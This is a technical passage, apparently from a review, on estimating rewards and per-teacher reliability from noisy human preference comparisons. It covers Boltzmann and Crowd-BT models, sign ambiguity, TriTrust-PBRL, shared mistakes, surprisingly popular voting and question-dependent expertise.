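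*Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) assumes that a teacher estimates the reward of each option with some error and picks the option with the higher estimate. Some teachers make larger errors than others. For one common error distribution, this gives the Boltzmann formula with a separate β for each teacher.

The two models can agree closely on hard questions and diverge on easy ones. The table compares a Crowd-BT teacher with an η of 0.8 and a Boltzmann teacher with a β of 0.57, chosen so that they match at a gap of 1:

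| Reward gap | Better option chosen, η = 0.8 | Better option chosen, β = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 53% | 53% |
| 1 | 64% | 64% |
| 5 | 80% | 95% |
| 10 | 80% | over 99% |

The Crowd-BT teacher answers correctly at most 80% of the time, however easy the question. This describes someone who pays attention 60% of the time and clicks at random the other 40%. The Boltzmann teacher always tries but has trouble seeing small differences in reward, so they make almost no mistakes when the difference is large enough.

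On close questions, the two models differ in how accurate the best teachers can be. At a reward gap of 0.2, a Crowd-BT teacher with an η of 1 picks the better option 55% of the time, which is the highest accuracy that model allows. A Boltzmann teacher with a β of 3 picks it 65% of the time. Crowd-BT could match this expert by scaling up all the rewards, but it would then have to model the other teachers' mistakes on close questions as reversed answers.

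The choice of model also affects how much a single misclick lowers a teacher's estimated reliability. Suppose a careful teacher answers 21 comparisons, each with a reward gap of 5, and misclicks once. In the Boltzmann model, only a low β makes that error likely, so the estimate is ln(20)/5, or about 0.6, even if the teacher's true β is 3. In Crowd-BT, the same teacher's estimated η is 0.96, close to its maximum. Real teachers probably have both lapses in attention and limited discernment, and each model has only one parameter per teacher to represent both.

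Jin and colleagues point out that their approach extends naturally to rankings of three or more options, since the teacher can sort the estimated rewards. Crowd-BT has no natural equivalent. This makes their approach more practical when annotators rank several responses at once, as the InstructGPT contractors did.

### What modelling teachers gains in simulation

Jin and colleagues fit their model by alternately making small adjustments to the rewards while holding each β fixed, and to each β while holding the rewards fixed, much as Dawid and Skene alternate between answers and teachers. Reversing the sign of every reward and every β would fit the answers equally well, so they start every teacher's β at 1, which assumes that most teachers are trustworthy. Their proof that the estimates converge on the true values, apart from sampling error, applies only if the starting point is close enough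 to those values.

They tested the method on simulated data with 20 options and nine teachers, repeating each test 100 times. In some tests three teachers were much more reliable than the other six, and in others all nine were alike. The table converts their results into the share of pairs that each method put in the correct order:

| Teachers | Share of comparisons answered | Pooling | Crowd-BT | Jin and colleagues |
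|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three with β = 10, six with β = 0.25 | 80% | 94% | 98% | 98% |
| Three with β = 10, six with β = 0.25 | 20% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| All nine with β = 2.5 | 80% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| All nine with β = 2.5 | 20% | 91% | 90% | 90% |

With very unequal teachers and few answers, modelling reliability cut the share of misordered pairs from 14% to 6%. It raised that share by about one percentage point when the teachers were equally good and answers were scarce, because the learner had to estimate nine reliabilities that were all the same. Crowd-BT did as well as the Boltzmann model, even though the researchers had generated the data from the Boltzmann model. Modelling the teachers at all mattered much more in these tests than the choice between the two models.

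### Asking every teacher about the same pair

The Boltzmann model allows a simple way to compare two teachers directly. If a teacher picks the better of two options with probability P, the formula can be rearranged to

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β × reward gap

The left-hand side is the log-odds weight from the voting rule, so on any given pair, the best weight for a Boltzmann teacher is proportional to β. The right-hand side contains two unknowns, β and the reward gap. When two teachers compare the same pair, the reward gap is the same for both, so the learner can divide one teacher's log odds by the other's to get the ratio of their βs. If one teacher picks the better option 73% of the time and another picks it 95% of the time, their log odds are 0.99 and 2.94, so the second teacher's β is about three times the first's.

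Freedman and colleagues prove this result. A common pair gives only relative values of β unless the learner knows the reward gap for that pair. In a case study that treats COVID-19 tests as the teachers, the researchers chose the reward gap between a healthy and an infected patient and used published figures on how often each test detects an infection. They calculated a β of 0.36 for symptom surveys, 1.32 for antigen tests and 2.54 for laboratory PCR tests.

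They also tried the method in a simulation with two teachers, whose true βs were 0.01 and 1. After 1,000 random steps, the learner estimated both values and rescaled them so that the larger was 1. Over 100 runs the mean squared error was 0.061, which the researchers consider accurate. This is fairly weak evidence, because the typical error is then about 0.25, which is large beside a true value of 0.01. The rescaling also guarantees that one estimate equals 1, which is correct whenever the learner has identified the better teacher. The simulation shows that the method can tell a fairly careful teacher from one who is almost guessing, but not that it can measure the ratio of their βs.

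Estimating the ratio of two teachers' log odds takes many answers. Suppose each teacher compares the same pair 100 times, and the first picks the better option 73 times. The estimated ratio is 2.5 if the second teacher picks it 92 times and 3.9 if the second picks it 98 times, yet a teacher whose true rate is 95% could easily produce either result. The pair also has to be moderately difficult. If it is too easy, both teachers are right almost every time and their log odds depend on a few mistakes. If the options are too close, both teachers' log odds are near zero. A person who sees the same pair a hundred times will also remember their earlier answers, so the answers won't be independent.

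### Estimating rewards and reliability together

Teachers don't need a pair in common, as long as their comparisons overlap in other ways. Suppose one teacher picks A over B 62% of the time and B over C 62% of the time. The log odds are 0.49 for each pair, and because reward gaps add up, this teacher's log odds for A over C should be 0.98. If a second teacher, who has compared only A with C, picks A 95% of the time, the log odds are 2.94, and the ratio of the two teachers' βs is again about 3.

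*Relatively Rational* (Yamagata et al., 2024) presents an algorithm that jointly estimates the rewards and the ratios between teachers' βs from ordinary choices, without extra calibration data. It relies on the shared-reward assumption, since the reward gap between A and C cancels out only if it is the same for both teachers. In tests where agents acted on the learned rewards, the algorithm did better than methods that treat all teachers as equally rational.

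Joint estimation can't help when the comparisons don't overlap enough. In the earlier example, one teacher compared only A with B and the other only A with C. No algorithm could recover the two βs from their answers, because any positive values would fit with a suitable choice of rewards. A developer who sends experts and generalists separate questions therefore needs to give both groups some of the same questions too.

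Shejole and colleagues use the Boltzmann model too, with each β between −1 and 1, and fit it by EM without gold questions. Crowd-BT, they note, needs gold questions to set its initial estimates of the workers. Their method alternates between two steps. In the first, the learner takes its current estimates and calculates a number κ for each comparison, which is 0.25 when the predicted choice is a coin flip and smaller when the prediction is more certain. In the second, it recalculates each teacher's β as

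β = Σd / (2 Σκd²)

where d is the reward of the option the teacher chose minus the reward of the one they rejected, and the sums run over all of that teacher's comparisons. It finds the best rewards for these βs by solving a set of linear equations, and goes back and forth between βs and rewards until they settle. The purpose of κ is to replace the logistic penalty with a parabola that touches it at the current estimate, because the minimum of a parabola has an exact formula.

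For instance, suppose a teacher has made ten comparisons, all with a reward gap of 1, and picked the better option seven times. The sum of d is 7 − 3, or 4. Starting from a β of 1, κ is 0.231 for every comparison, so the new β is 4 / (2 × 2.31), or 0.87. A second round gives 0.85, which matches the exact answer, ln(7/3), to two decimals. If the teacher had picked the better option only five times, the sum would be zero, and so would β.

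The researchers prove that no round makes the observed answers less probable and that the estimates converge, though not necessarily to the best overall solution. Part of the proof requires a number of comparisons proportional to the number of teachers times the number of options. For the age dataset, that product is about 37 million before multiplying by a constant that the researchers don't specify. The dataset has only about 250,000 comparisons, so using the method there has to be justified by its results.

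They tested it on the photographs and on a smaller dataset in which 624 workers judged which of two passages was harder to read. Both have an external standard, age in one case and reading level in the other. The percentages are the share of pairs that each method put in the correct order:

| Method | Photographs | Passages | Running time, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 79.01% | 68.04% | 0.9 seconds |
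| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% | 138 seconds |
| Jin and colleagues | 79.20% | 69.53% | 83 seconds |
| Shejole and colleagues | 79.21% | 69.59% | 6.6 seconds |

On the photographs, modelling 4,091 workers individually improved on pooling by only 0.2 percentage points, probably in part because the gold questions had already removed the worst workers. On the passages, the improvement was 1.5 to 2 points, and Crowd-BT, introduced with that dataset, did best. The new method's clearest advantage over the older ones is speed.

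The benefit grew when Shejole and colleagues added simulated bad workers to the photograph data, raising their share in steps to 44% of the workforce. Some of these workers chose at random, some always favoured one side of the screen, and some deliberately gave the wrong answer. Pooling became much less accurate, while the two Boltzmann methods held up best, followed by Crowd-BT.

All these methods need enough answers from each teacher. In another simulation, Shejole and colleagues kept the total at 25,000 comparisons and increased the number of workers from 500 to 8,000, so the average per worker fell from 50 to about three. Every method became less accurate, Crowd-BT much faster than the new method. With three comparisons, even a worker who guesses has a one-in-eight chance of getting them all right.

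## What agreement between teachers cannot show

Flukes like that become rare when each teacher answers more questions. But some uncertainty remains however many answers the learner collects, because very different combinations of rewards and reliabilities can predict exactly the same choices. The learner then has to make an assumption to choose between them, or use evidence other than the answers.

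### Scale and sign

As with a single teacher, doubling every β and halving every reward gap leaves the predictions unchanged. This ambiguity of scale is mostly harmless. The options stay in the same order, and a gamble that was worth taking still is, because all gains and losses shrink by the same factor. The learner can therefore pick a unit. Shejole and colleagues, for example, rescale the rewards after every round so that their root mean square is 1, and adjust the βs to match. The unit does matter, however, when a learner weighs reward against something it measures separately, such as an expert's fee.

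The ambiguity of sign is more dangerous. Reversing every reward gap and every β changes no prediction either. Suppose that Ana and Ben each pick A over B 73% of the time, and Cora picks A 27% of the time. Two explanations fit equally well:

| | A is better | B is better |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of A minus reward of B | 1 | −1 |
| β of Ana and Ben | 1 | −1 |
| β of Cora | −1 | 1 |
| Ana and Ben pick A | 73% | 73% |
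| Cora picks A | 27% | 27% |

Either Cora's answers are consistently the reverse of what the true reward implies, or Ana's and Ben's are. A thousand more answers from each of them would not show which, and neither would fixing the reward's scale, since a reward and its reverse have the same root mean square. A system trained on the wrong explanation would pursue the outcomes it should most avoid.

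A teacher can have a negative β without being hostile, for example by misreading the instructions and always marking the worse response. A learner can avoid the ambiguity by ruling out negative values, but it then has to treat Cora as if she were guessing, which wastes her answers.

### What overlapping questions can settle

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, prove that scale and sign are the only important ambiguities if the teachers' questions overlap enough. They give each teacher a trust value, which is a β that can be negative. Suppose two sets of rewards and trust values, (R, β) and (R′, β′), predict the same probabilities for every comparison the teachers made. Under two conditions, there must be a number a, other than zero, and a number b such that

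R′ = aR + b, and β′ = β / a for every teacher

If a is 2, every reward gap doubles and every β halves. If a is −1, every reward gap and every β changes sign. Adding b to every reward affects no comparison. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it, so the rewards and trust values here are identifiable except for a and b.

Both conditions are about who compared what:

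- Connected options: draw a line between two options whenever a teacher with non-zero trust has compared them. The lines must join all the options into one network.
- Connected teachers: draw a line between two teachers whenever both have compared the same pair, and the options in that pair differ in reward. These lines must join all teachers with non-zero trust into one network.

The logistic curve gives different probabilities for different inputs, so if both sets predict the same choices for a teacher, β times the reward gap must be the same in both for every pair that teacher compared. Going from one set to the other therefore multiplies all of those reward gaps by β/β′. Two teachers who have compared the same pair must have the same factor, because that pair has only one reward gap in each set. Since the teachers form one network, they all have the same factor, a. Adding up the gaps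 along a path from one option to any other then gives the formula for R′.

In the earlier example, one teacher compares only A with B and another compares only A with C. These comparisons connect all three options, but the teachers have no pair in common. Each teacher's reward gap can therefore change in size or sign independently of the other's, so A could be the best, middle or worst option.

The second condition is stricter than necessary, because teachers' comparisons can overlap in ways other than through a common pair. But no amount of overlap removes the sign ambiguity. The theorem also assumes that all teachers share one reward and that each follows the logistic curve with a fixed β.

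### Letting the majority fix the sign

Hosseini and colleagues' method, TriTrust-PBRL, learns the trust values together with the rewards. (PBRL stands for preference-based reinforcement learning.) One neural network computes the rewards, and each teacher has one trust value. After each comparison, the learner changes the teacher's trust in proportion to

(1 if the teacher chose i, otherwise 0, minus the predicted probability of i) × (R(i) − R(j))

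Suppose a teacher's trust is 0, so the model gives each option a 50% chance of being picked, and the learned rewards of the two options differ by 1. If the teacher picks the higher-reward option 73% of the time, the average push on their trust is 0.73 − 0.5, or +0.23. The average push is 0 for a teacher who guesses and −0.23 for one who picks the higher-reward option 27% of the time. Trust therefore rises for reliable teachers, stays near zero for guessers and becomes negative for teachers who usually pick the lower-reward option.

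When the learner updates the rewards, it multiplies the effect of each answer by the teacher's trust. It follows teachers with positive trust, mostly ignores those with trust near zero, and reverses the answers of those with negative trust. To fix the scale, it divides all trust values by the largest absolute value, so at least one teacher always has a trust of 1 or −1. An extra weight further reduces the influence of teachers with trust near zero.

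The sign depends on how training starts. All teachers begin with equal trust, and the network begins with a reward of zero for everything. Because every reward gap is zero, the trust values can't change in the first step. That step therefore counts all teachers' answers equally, and if most of the informative answers come from reliable teachers, the rewards move in the right direction. Trust then rises for teachers who agree with these rewards and falls for those who don't, which reinforces the direction.

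This is why the method needs the reliable-majority condition, which requires reliable teachers to outnumber systematically reversed ones. Teachers who guess have little effect because their answers cancel out. Counting teachers is enough only if they all give about the same number of answers and are about equally consistent. If every answer has equal weight, one reversed teacher who answers four times as often as each of three reliable ones can reverse the learned reward. Workloads can be very uneven in practice, as they were among Anthropic's crowdworkers.

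### Testing the majority rule

Hosseini and colleagues first tested the method on simulated answers, without training a robot. Each of four simulated teachers compared 256 pairs of trajectories, which are records of what an agent did over 50 time steps. No two teachers saw the same trajectories. Reliable teachers had a β of 1, guessers 0 and reversed teachers −1. The researchers repeated each test with 200 random seeds and counted a run as correct if the correlation between the learned and true rewards was above 0.5:

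| Teachers | Correct, rewards start at zero | Correct, rewards start large and random |
|---|---|---|
| Three reliable, one guessing | 100% | 18% |
| Three reliable, one reversed | 100% | 36% |
| One reliable, three reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

When rewards start at zero, the method always follows the majority, even when the majority is wrong. With three reliable teachers and one reversed, the average trust values were about 0.84 for the reliable teachers and −0.84 for the reversed one. With one reliable teacher and three reversed, the learner inverted the reliable teacher's answers.

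The researchers attribute the poor results in the last column to the random starting rewards, which send the learner in an arbitrary direction before the teachers have any influence. But an arbitrary direction should be right about half the time, and with a reliable majority the method did worse than that. A likely reason is that large random rewards lead to confident wrong predictions, which lower the learner's trust in every teacher. Trust starts at only 0.01, so it can easily turn negative for all of them at once, and the learner then inverts the majority. This would also explain why the random start did better when most teachers were reversed. Small random rewards, about the size a neural network normally begins with, still gave the right direction in at least 92% of runs with a reliable majority, so the rewards don't have to start at exactly zero.

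The researchers also tried all 66 mixtures of reliable, guessing and reversed teachers in a group of ten. When reliable teachers outnumbered reversed ones, the learner found the right direction in about 99% of runs on average. When the two were equal in number, it did little better than chance, and when reversed teachers outnumbered reliable ones, it usually learned the reverse of the true reward.

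A teacher who sometimes gives reversed answers is less useful than one who always does. When the fourth teacher switched at random between reliable and reversed answers, giving each half the time, the learned trust was about zero. Zero is the best single trust value for this teacher, because overall the teacher picks the better option exactly half the time.

### Robot tasks

The team then used the learned rewards to train simulated robots. In a task called Sweep-Into, a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole. Three of the four simulated teachers were reliable and one was reversed. TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with near zero for PEBBLE, an existing method that gives every answer equal weight. A robot trained on the true reward reached 100%. RIME, which filters out individual answers that conflict with its current predictions, succeeded about half as often as TriTrust-PBRL.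 When the researchers replaced the reversed teacher with one that guessed, all the methods learned the task to some extent and the differences between them were smaller.

In another task, a simulated two-legged figure learned to walk from the answers of five teachers. With 500 comparisons from two reliable teachers and three guessers, it scored 263. Replacing one guesser with a reversed teacher raised the score to 533. The learner can invert a reversed teacher's answers, but it can learn nothing from a guesser's. The advantage appeared in three of the four such substitutions that the researchers could compare, and it had largely disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

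A model close to Crowd-BT, also tested on this task, learned more slowly and levelled off at about 850, compared with 950 for TriTrust-PBRL. The test gave signed trust an advantage, because the simulated teachers followed the same Boltzmann formula as TriTrust-PBRL.

These experiments are good evidence that signed trust works when its assumptions hold. They are weaker evidence about human teachers, who were not involved. The robot tasks used at most five teachers, and each teacher had the same β on every question. Shejole and colleagues used real answers, but the bad workers they added were simulated and always in the minority, so their test also met the reliable-majority condition.

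The robot tasks also did not meet the theorem's condition that teachers be connected, since no two teachers compared the same pair. The shared neural network links their answers instead, because training it on one teacher's comparisons also changes the rewards it estimates for trajectories that only other teachers judged. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that this helps in practice but doesn't guarantee that the data determine the rewards. In the simulations without robots, the learner was also given the correct mathematical form of the reward, which probably made it easier to combine the teachers' answers.

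### Mistakes that teachers share

A reliable majority can still be wrong about some questions. Suppose five teachers answer ten questions about drug interactions, each with two possible answers. Four studied the same outdated textbook, which is wrong about four of the ten. The fifth has read newer research and gets all ten right. The teachers therefore agree on six questions and split four to one on the others.

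If the learner scores the teachers against one another, as Dawid and Skene's method does, it starts from the shares of the votes. The common answer has a probability of 100% on six questions and 80% on the other four. Each of the four teachers gets an estimated accuracy of (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.8) / 10, or 92%. Faye gets (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.2) / 10, or 68%. The log-odds formula turns these into weights of 2.44 for each of the four and 0.75 for Faye, and the learner counts the votes again:

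| | True accuracy | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four teachers | 60% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| Faye | 100% | 68% | 60% |

After two rounds, the estimates are almost exactly backwards, and the learner is more than 99.9% sure of all four wrong answers. Adding more teachers who learned from the same textbook would make it even more certain.

No teacher in this example is reversed, so the reliable-majority condition holds. Reversing all the answers would correct the four mistakes but make the other six answers wrong. But the method treats the teachers' errors as independent, and the learner can't tell from the answers that they aren't, because four teachers who share a mistake give the same answers as four who are independently right.

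Knowing how confident people are doesn't solve this problem either. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because it is a large, famous city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who said yes were about as confident as those who said no, so weighting votes by confidence still gave the wrong answer.

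Voting can even amplify a mistake that many people share. In another of Prelec and colleagues' studies, art professionals judged whether modern artworks were worth more than $30,000. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of being right, while a majority vote was right only 10% of the time. Each professional had allowed for the fact that expensive works are rare, so combining their votes counted that fact many times.

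*The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) argues that when experts are in the minority, no method can recover the truth from people's opinions alone. With several questions, weighting teachers by reliability can sometimes favor a minority's answer, as it did with Ana and Ben, whose weights came from agreeing with the majority on other questions. Faye had no such advantage over the four, who agreed with the majority every time.

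### Gold questions as an anchor

To correct a wrong sign or a shared mistake, the learner needs information that doesn't depend on the teachers' agreement, such as gold questions, whose answers the developer already knows. Under the conditions of Hosseini and colleagues' theorem, and with enough answers, a single gold question could in principle fix the sign. If the developer knows that A is better than B, the learner can reject the reversed rewards for every option at once. To fix the scale, the learner would also need to know the size of the reward gap. Hosseini and colleagues leave the use of such external information to future work.

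Detecting shared mistakes takes more gold questions, and the questions must cover the subjects where the mistakes occur. If the developer picks them from the six questions on which everyone agrees, all five teachers get full marks and the scores don't distinguish Faye from the others. If they come from the other four, Faye scores 100% and her colleagues score zero. A developer who doesn't know about the mistake has no particular reason to test for it. If the person who wrote the gold answers used the same textbook, Faye's correct answers will be marked wrong.

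### Answers that are more popular than predicted

Prelec and colleagues propose a method that needs no known answers. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer it. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted on average. When people were asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. Yes therefore got fewer votes than predicted, and the method correctly chose no.

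To explain why this works, the researchers compare simplified versions of two questions, one about Philadelphia and one about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. In their Philadelphia model, 67% of people would say yes if the city were not the capital and 95% if it were. People know these percentages but not which case is real. Someone who is 67% sure that Philadelphia is the capital therefore predicts that 0.67 × 95% + 0.33 × 67%, or 86%, will say yes. The Columbia model works in the same way, with different percentages:

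| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes predicted by those who say yes | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes predicted by those who say no | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Right answer | No | Yes |

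The two questions have the same votes and confidence levels but different predictions, so no method that uses only votes and confidence levels could get both right.

The researchers tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. Overall, it made 21% fewer errors than majority voting, with 48% fewer on state capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge. On the 290 questions for which people also gave their confidence, it made 24% fewer errors than confidence-weighted voting.

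Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan tested the same idea on rankings in *SP-Rank* (2026). They asked 1,152 people to judge countries by population, films by earnings and paintings by auction price, and usually also to predict what others would say. In one test, people ranked four items at a time and the researchers combined the results into a ranking of 50. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance, votes alone scored 0.13 with one standard voting rule and 0.40 with another. Adding the predictions raised these scores to 0.54 and 0.62.

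The method is guaranteed to find the right answer only if people reason well about each other. Prelec and colleagues assume that everyone shares the same background knowledge and knows how common each answer would be, whichever answer is true. They also assume that, given the true answer, each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's. People who know the truth must therefore know that the mistake is common. If those who say no in the Philadelphia example expected only one person in seven to say yes, the average prediction of the yes vote would fall to 62%, below the actual 67%, and the method would choose the wrong answer. It would also fail if a rumour had persuaded more people of the wrong answer than anyone predicted.

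People don't have to make perfect predictions, though. The result doesn't change if they predict only for the case they consider more likely. If some find the prediction too hard and say 50%, the result moves closer to a majority vote. Language models may be less suitable as teachers for this method. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) reports that choosing the surprisingly popular answer did worse than majority voting when language models supplied the answers.

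The method is also harder to use for reward learning, because each teacher has to answer an extra question and several teachers have to judge the same pair, whereas many preference datasets have only one judgement per pair. The tests above also used questions with factual answers. When people want different things, an unexpectedly popular choice is not necessarily better.

### Copying the expected consensus

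Scoring teachers by agreement also gives them a reason to stop answering honestly. Suppose Faye loses work or pay if her estimated reliability falls. If she answers honestly, her estimated accuracy is 60%. If she gives the textbook's answers to the four disputed questions, it rises to 100%, and the learner loses its only evidence that those answers might be wrong. Someone who knows nothing about drugs could score just as high by guessing what most people will say.

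Developers who filter answers by agreement have a similar problem. NVIDIA's rule of keeping only the three closest judgements, for example, would discard Faye's answer to every disputed question.

Copying can also make the surprisingly popular method fail. In the Philadelphia example, 67% of people say yes, and on average people predict that 81% will. If half of those who know better copy the majority and say yes, the share rises to 83%. Yes then becomes the surprisingly popular answer, unless people expected the copying and raised their predictions.

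Gold questions discourage copying only if teachers can't recognise them and some of them have a right answer that most people get wrong. Easy gold questions don't help, because a teacher who copies the consensus will answer them correctly.

Another remedy is to reward teachers for surprisingly popular answers instead of common ones. Prelec and colleagues recommend the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring rule, mainly to stop people from manipulating the result with dishonest predictions. It scores an answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its actual to its predicted share of the votes, and also rewards accurate predictions. In the Philadelphia example, "no" is 1.75 times as common as predicted and "yes" only 0.82 times, so those who answer "no" score higher even though they are in the minority. The rule encourages honesty as long as teachers expect the others to be honest, so it offers less protection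 once copying is common.

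## Expertise that changes with the question

Faye's four colleagues got six drug interactions right and four wrong. A single accuracy of 60% describes them poorly because it fits neither set of questions. Many teachers are uneven in this way. A tax lawyer may make almost no errors on tax law and do no better than chance on medication doses.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman call the resulting difficulty the expertise problem. In their version of the Boltzmann formula, the rationality parameter depends on the question:

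P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(i, j) × (R(i) − R(j))))

All teachers share the same true reward, but each has its own expertise function, β(i, j), which gives the teacher's expertise on each pair of options. The learner isn't given these functions, so it has to work out which teachers are reliable on which questions, and then choose teachers and questions so that the system it trains earns a high true reward.

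### Simulated specialists

To study the problem, Daniels-Koch and Freedman programmed four artificial teachers, each with a specialty in a different region of the task. They reduced each clip of behaviour to one or more numbers and spaced the specialties evenly over the range of those numbers. A teacher's β is 1 when both clips lie at the centre of the specialty, and it falls along a bell curve as either clip moves away. If one number, x, describes each clip, the formula is

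β(i, j) = exp(−b² × ((x(i) − c)² + (x(j) − c)²))

where c is the centre of the specialty and b sets how quickly expertise fades. The paper prints this formula without the minus sign, which would make teachers more reliable the further a question lay from their specialty. The rest of the paper shows that the researchers meant the opposite.

Suppose the four specialties are centred on 1, 2, 3 and 4, b is 1, and the two clips in each question differ in reward by 3:

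| Positions of the two clips | Best teacher for the question | That teacher's β | Better clip chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | First | 1 | 95% |
| 1 and 2 | First or second | 0.37 | 75% |
| 1 and 3 | Second | 0.14 | 60% |
| 1 and 4 | Second or third | 0.007 | just over 50% |

No teacher is well suited to compare two clips from distant regions, even when each clip is at the centre of some teacher's specialty. Daniels-Koch and Freedman call these comparisons inter-domain queries.

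Real specialists may behave differently from simulated ones. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether an employer may dismiss a driver who has had a seizure. One draft gets the law right but misstates the risk of another seizure, and the other gets the risk right but misstates the law. The simulated specialists would guess. A real lawyer might notice only the legal error and a real doctor only the medical one, so they would confidently pick different drafts.

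### What knowing the specialists gained

The researchers trained agents with PEBBLE on two simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart, and making a two-legged figure walk. The maximum score on each is 1,000. For every question, the learner either picked one of the four teachers at random or picked the one with the highest β. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the final score over five runs:

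| Choice of teacher | Choice of question | Cartpole | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Disagreement | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Highest β | Disagreement | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Highest β | Similarity | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Highest β | Hybrid | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

On the walker, choosing the best teacher clearly helped. The average gain was 631 points, with a standard 95% confidence interval from about 400 to 860. On cartpole the average gain was 360 points, but results varied so much between runs that the interval extends from a loss of about 130 to a gain of about 850. Daniels-Koch and Freedman describe the improvement as significant on both tasks. The cartpole result also favors choosing the best teacher, but five runs are too few to establish that the improvement there is significant.

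The researchers gave the learner each teacher's expertise function, so it did not have to work out who was good at what. The experiment therefore measures how much a learner could gain from perfect knowledge of expertise, which no developer has about real people.

The changes to question selection had less effect. Disagreement sampling trains several reward networks and favours pairs of clips for which they predict different rewards. Similarity sampling favours pairs of clips that lie close together, so it avoids inter-domain queries. But two similar clips often have nearly the same reward, and then even an expert's answer is close to random. The researchers suggest this as a reason for the lower cartpole score. Their hybrid method favours similar pairs on which the networks disagree.

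Scores vary so much between runs that none of the differences in average score between the three ways of choosing questions is convincing. Similarity sampling did make the walker's results steadier, with a standard deviation of 21 instead of 95. Avoiding inter-domain queries altogether would also have a drawback, because the answers can't show which of two regions has the higher reward if no chain of comparisons connects them.

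### Hard questions and weak judges

A learner cannot infer an expertise function from choices without restricting how expertise can vary. The choices depend only on β multiplied by the reward gap, so if β can take any positive value for each pair, they show only which option is better. Each practical method therefore imposes some such restriction.

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009), let reliability vary with the difficulty of the question. Their model, GLAD, is for questions with two possible answers, such as whether a face is smiling. If P is the probability that a labeller answers correctly, then

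ln(P / (1 − P)) = ability × easiness

In GLAD, each labeller has one ability, which can be negative, and each question has one easiness, which is always positive. This closely resembles the Boltzmann formula, with ability in place of β and easiness in place of the size of the reward gap. But reward gaps have to add up across options, while GLAD estimates each question's easiness separately.

GLAD alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the labellers' reliability, as Dawid and Skene's method does, but it also updates its estimate of how easy each question is in every round. The developer can supply gold questions by fixing their answers in advance.

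Whitehill and colleagues illustrated why difficulty matters with a simulation in which fifty labellers judged 1,000 images, half of them easy and half hard. Everyone got the easy images right. On the hard ones, good labellers were right 95% of the time and bad labellers 54%. GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of the images, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's method and 11.2% for majority voting.

The paper gives the ratio as 25 good labellers for every bad one, but a majority vote in such a group would almost never be wrong. The ratio is probably reversed, since a majority vote among 48 bad labellers and two good ones would be wrong about 10% to 13% of the time.

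A method that ignores difficulty averages each labeller's accuracy over easy and hard images:

| | Good labeller | Bad labeller | Bad labellers needed to match a good one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all images | 97.5% | 77% | |
| Log-odds weight | 3.66 | 1.21 | 3 |
| Accuracy on hard images | 95% | 54% | |
| Log-odds weight | 2.94 | 0.16 | 18 |

The easy images make the bad labellers look more accurate than they are on the hard ones. On the hard images, where the votes differ, a good labeller should get 18 times the weight of a bad one, but weights based on average accuracy would give it only three times as much.

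Whitehill and colleagues also tested GLAD on real answers. Twenty online workers judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs were Duchenne smiles, which involve a muscle around the eyes and are associated with enjoyment. GLAD matched the judgments of two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, while majority voting matched them on 72%, a difference of ten photographs. Calling every smile non-Duchenne would have matched the experts on 64%, so neither method did very well on this task.

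GLAD still can't represent a specialist. It gives each labeller a single ability across all questions, so a labeller who is better than a colleague on one question is better on all of them. Suppose a lawyer has a β of 3 on legal questions and 0.3 on medical ones, and a doctor has the reverse. GLAD would give them about the same ability and treat them as interchangeable on both subjects.

### A separate reliability for every answer

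Deep Crowd-BT, a model by Zhang and Kashima (2021), in *Batch Reinforcement Learning from Crowds*, keeps the formula of Crowd-BT but replaces each teacher's constant η with a new value for every answer. A small neural network calculates this value from three inputs:

- The teacher's identity, which the model represents as a list of numbers that it adjusts during training.
- The other answers to the same question, together with the identities of the people who gave them.
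- The probability that the current reward model assigns to each option being chosen.

The other teachers' answers help because a judgement that contradicts several credible teachers is probably wrong, even if the teacher who made it is usually right. The reward model's prediction is a proxy for the question's difficulty. Calling two clips equally good is a small mistake when the reward model scores them similarly, and becomes more serious as the gap between their scores grows.

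But when the reliability estimate uses the prediction, an answer can receive a low reliability just because it conflicts with the current reward, and it then does little to correct that reward. Zhang and Kashima first train the reward model as if nearly all answers were correct, to give it a reasonable starting point. This step would not remove a mistake that most teachers share, and Faye's correct answers would then look unreliable because they disagree with both the other labels and the reward model.

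The experiments used recorded play from four Atari games and 2,500 simulated annotators. Each annotator answered at most 20 questions, and their chances of being right averaged 70%. Agents trained on the rewards from Deep Crowd-BT reached the highest final scores on Seaquest and Enduro. On Breakout and BeamRider, agents trained with majority voting finished close behind but learned more slowly.

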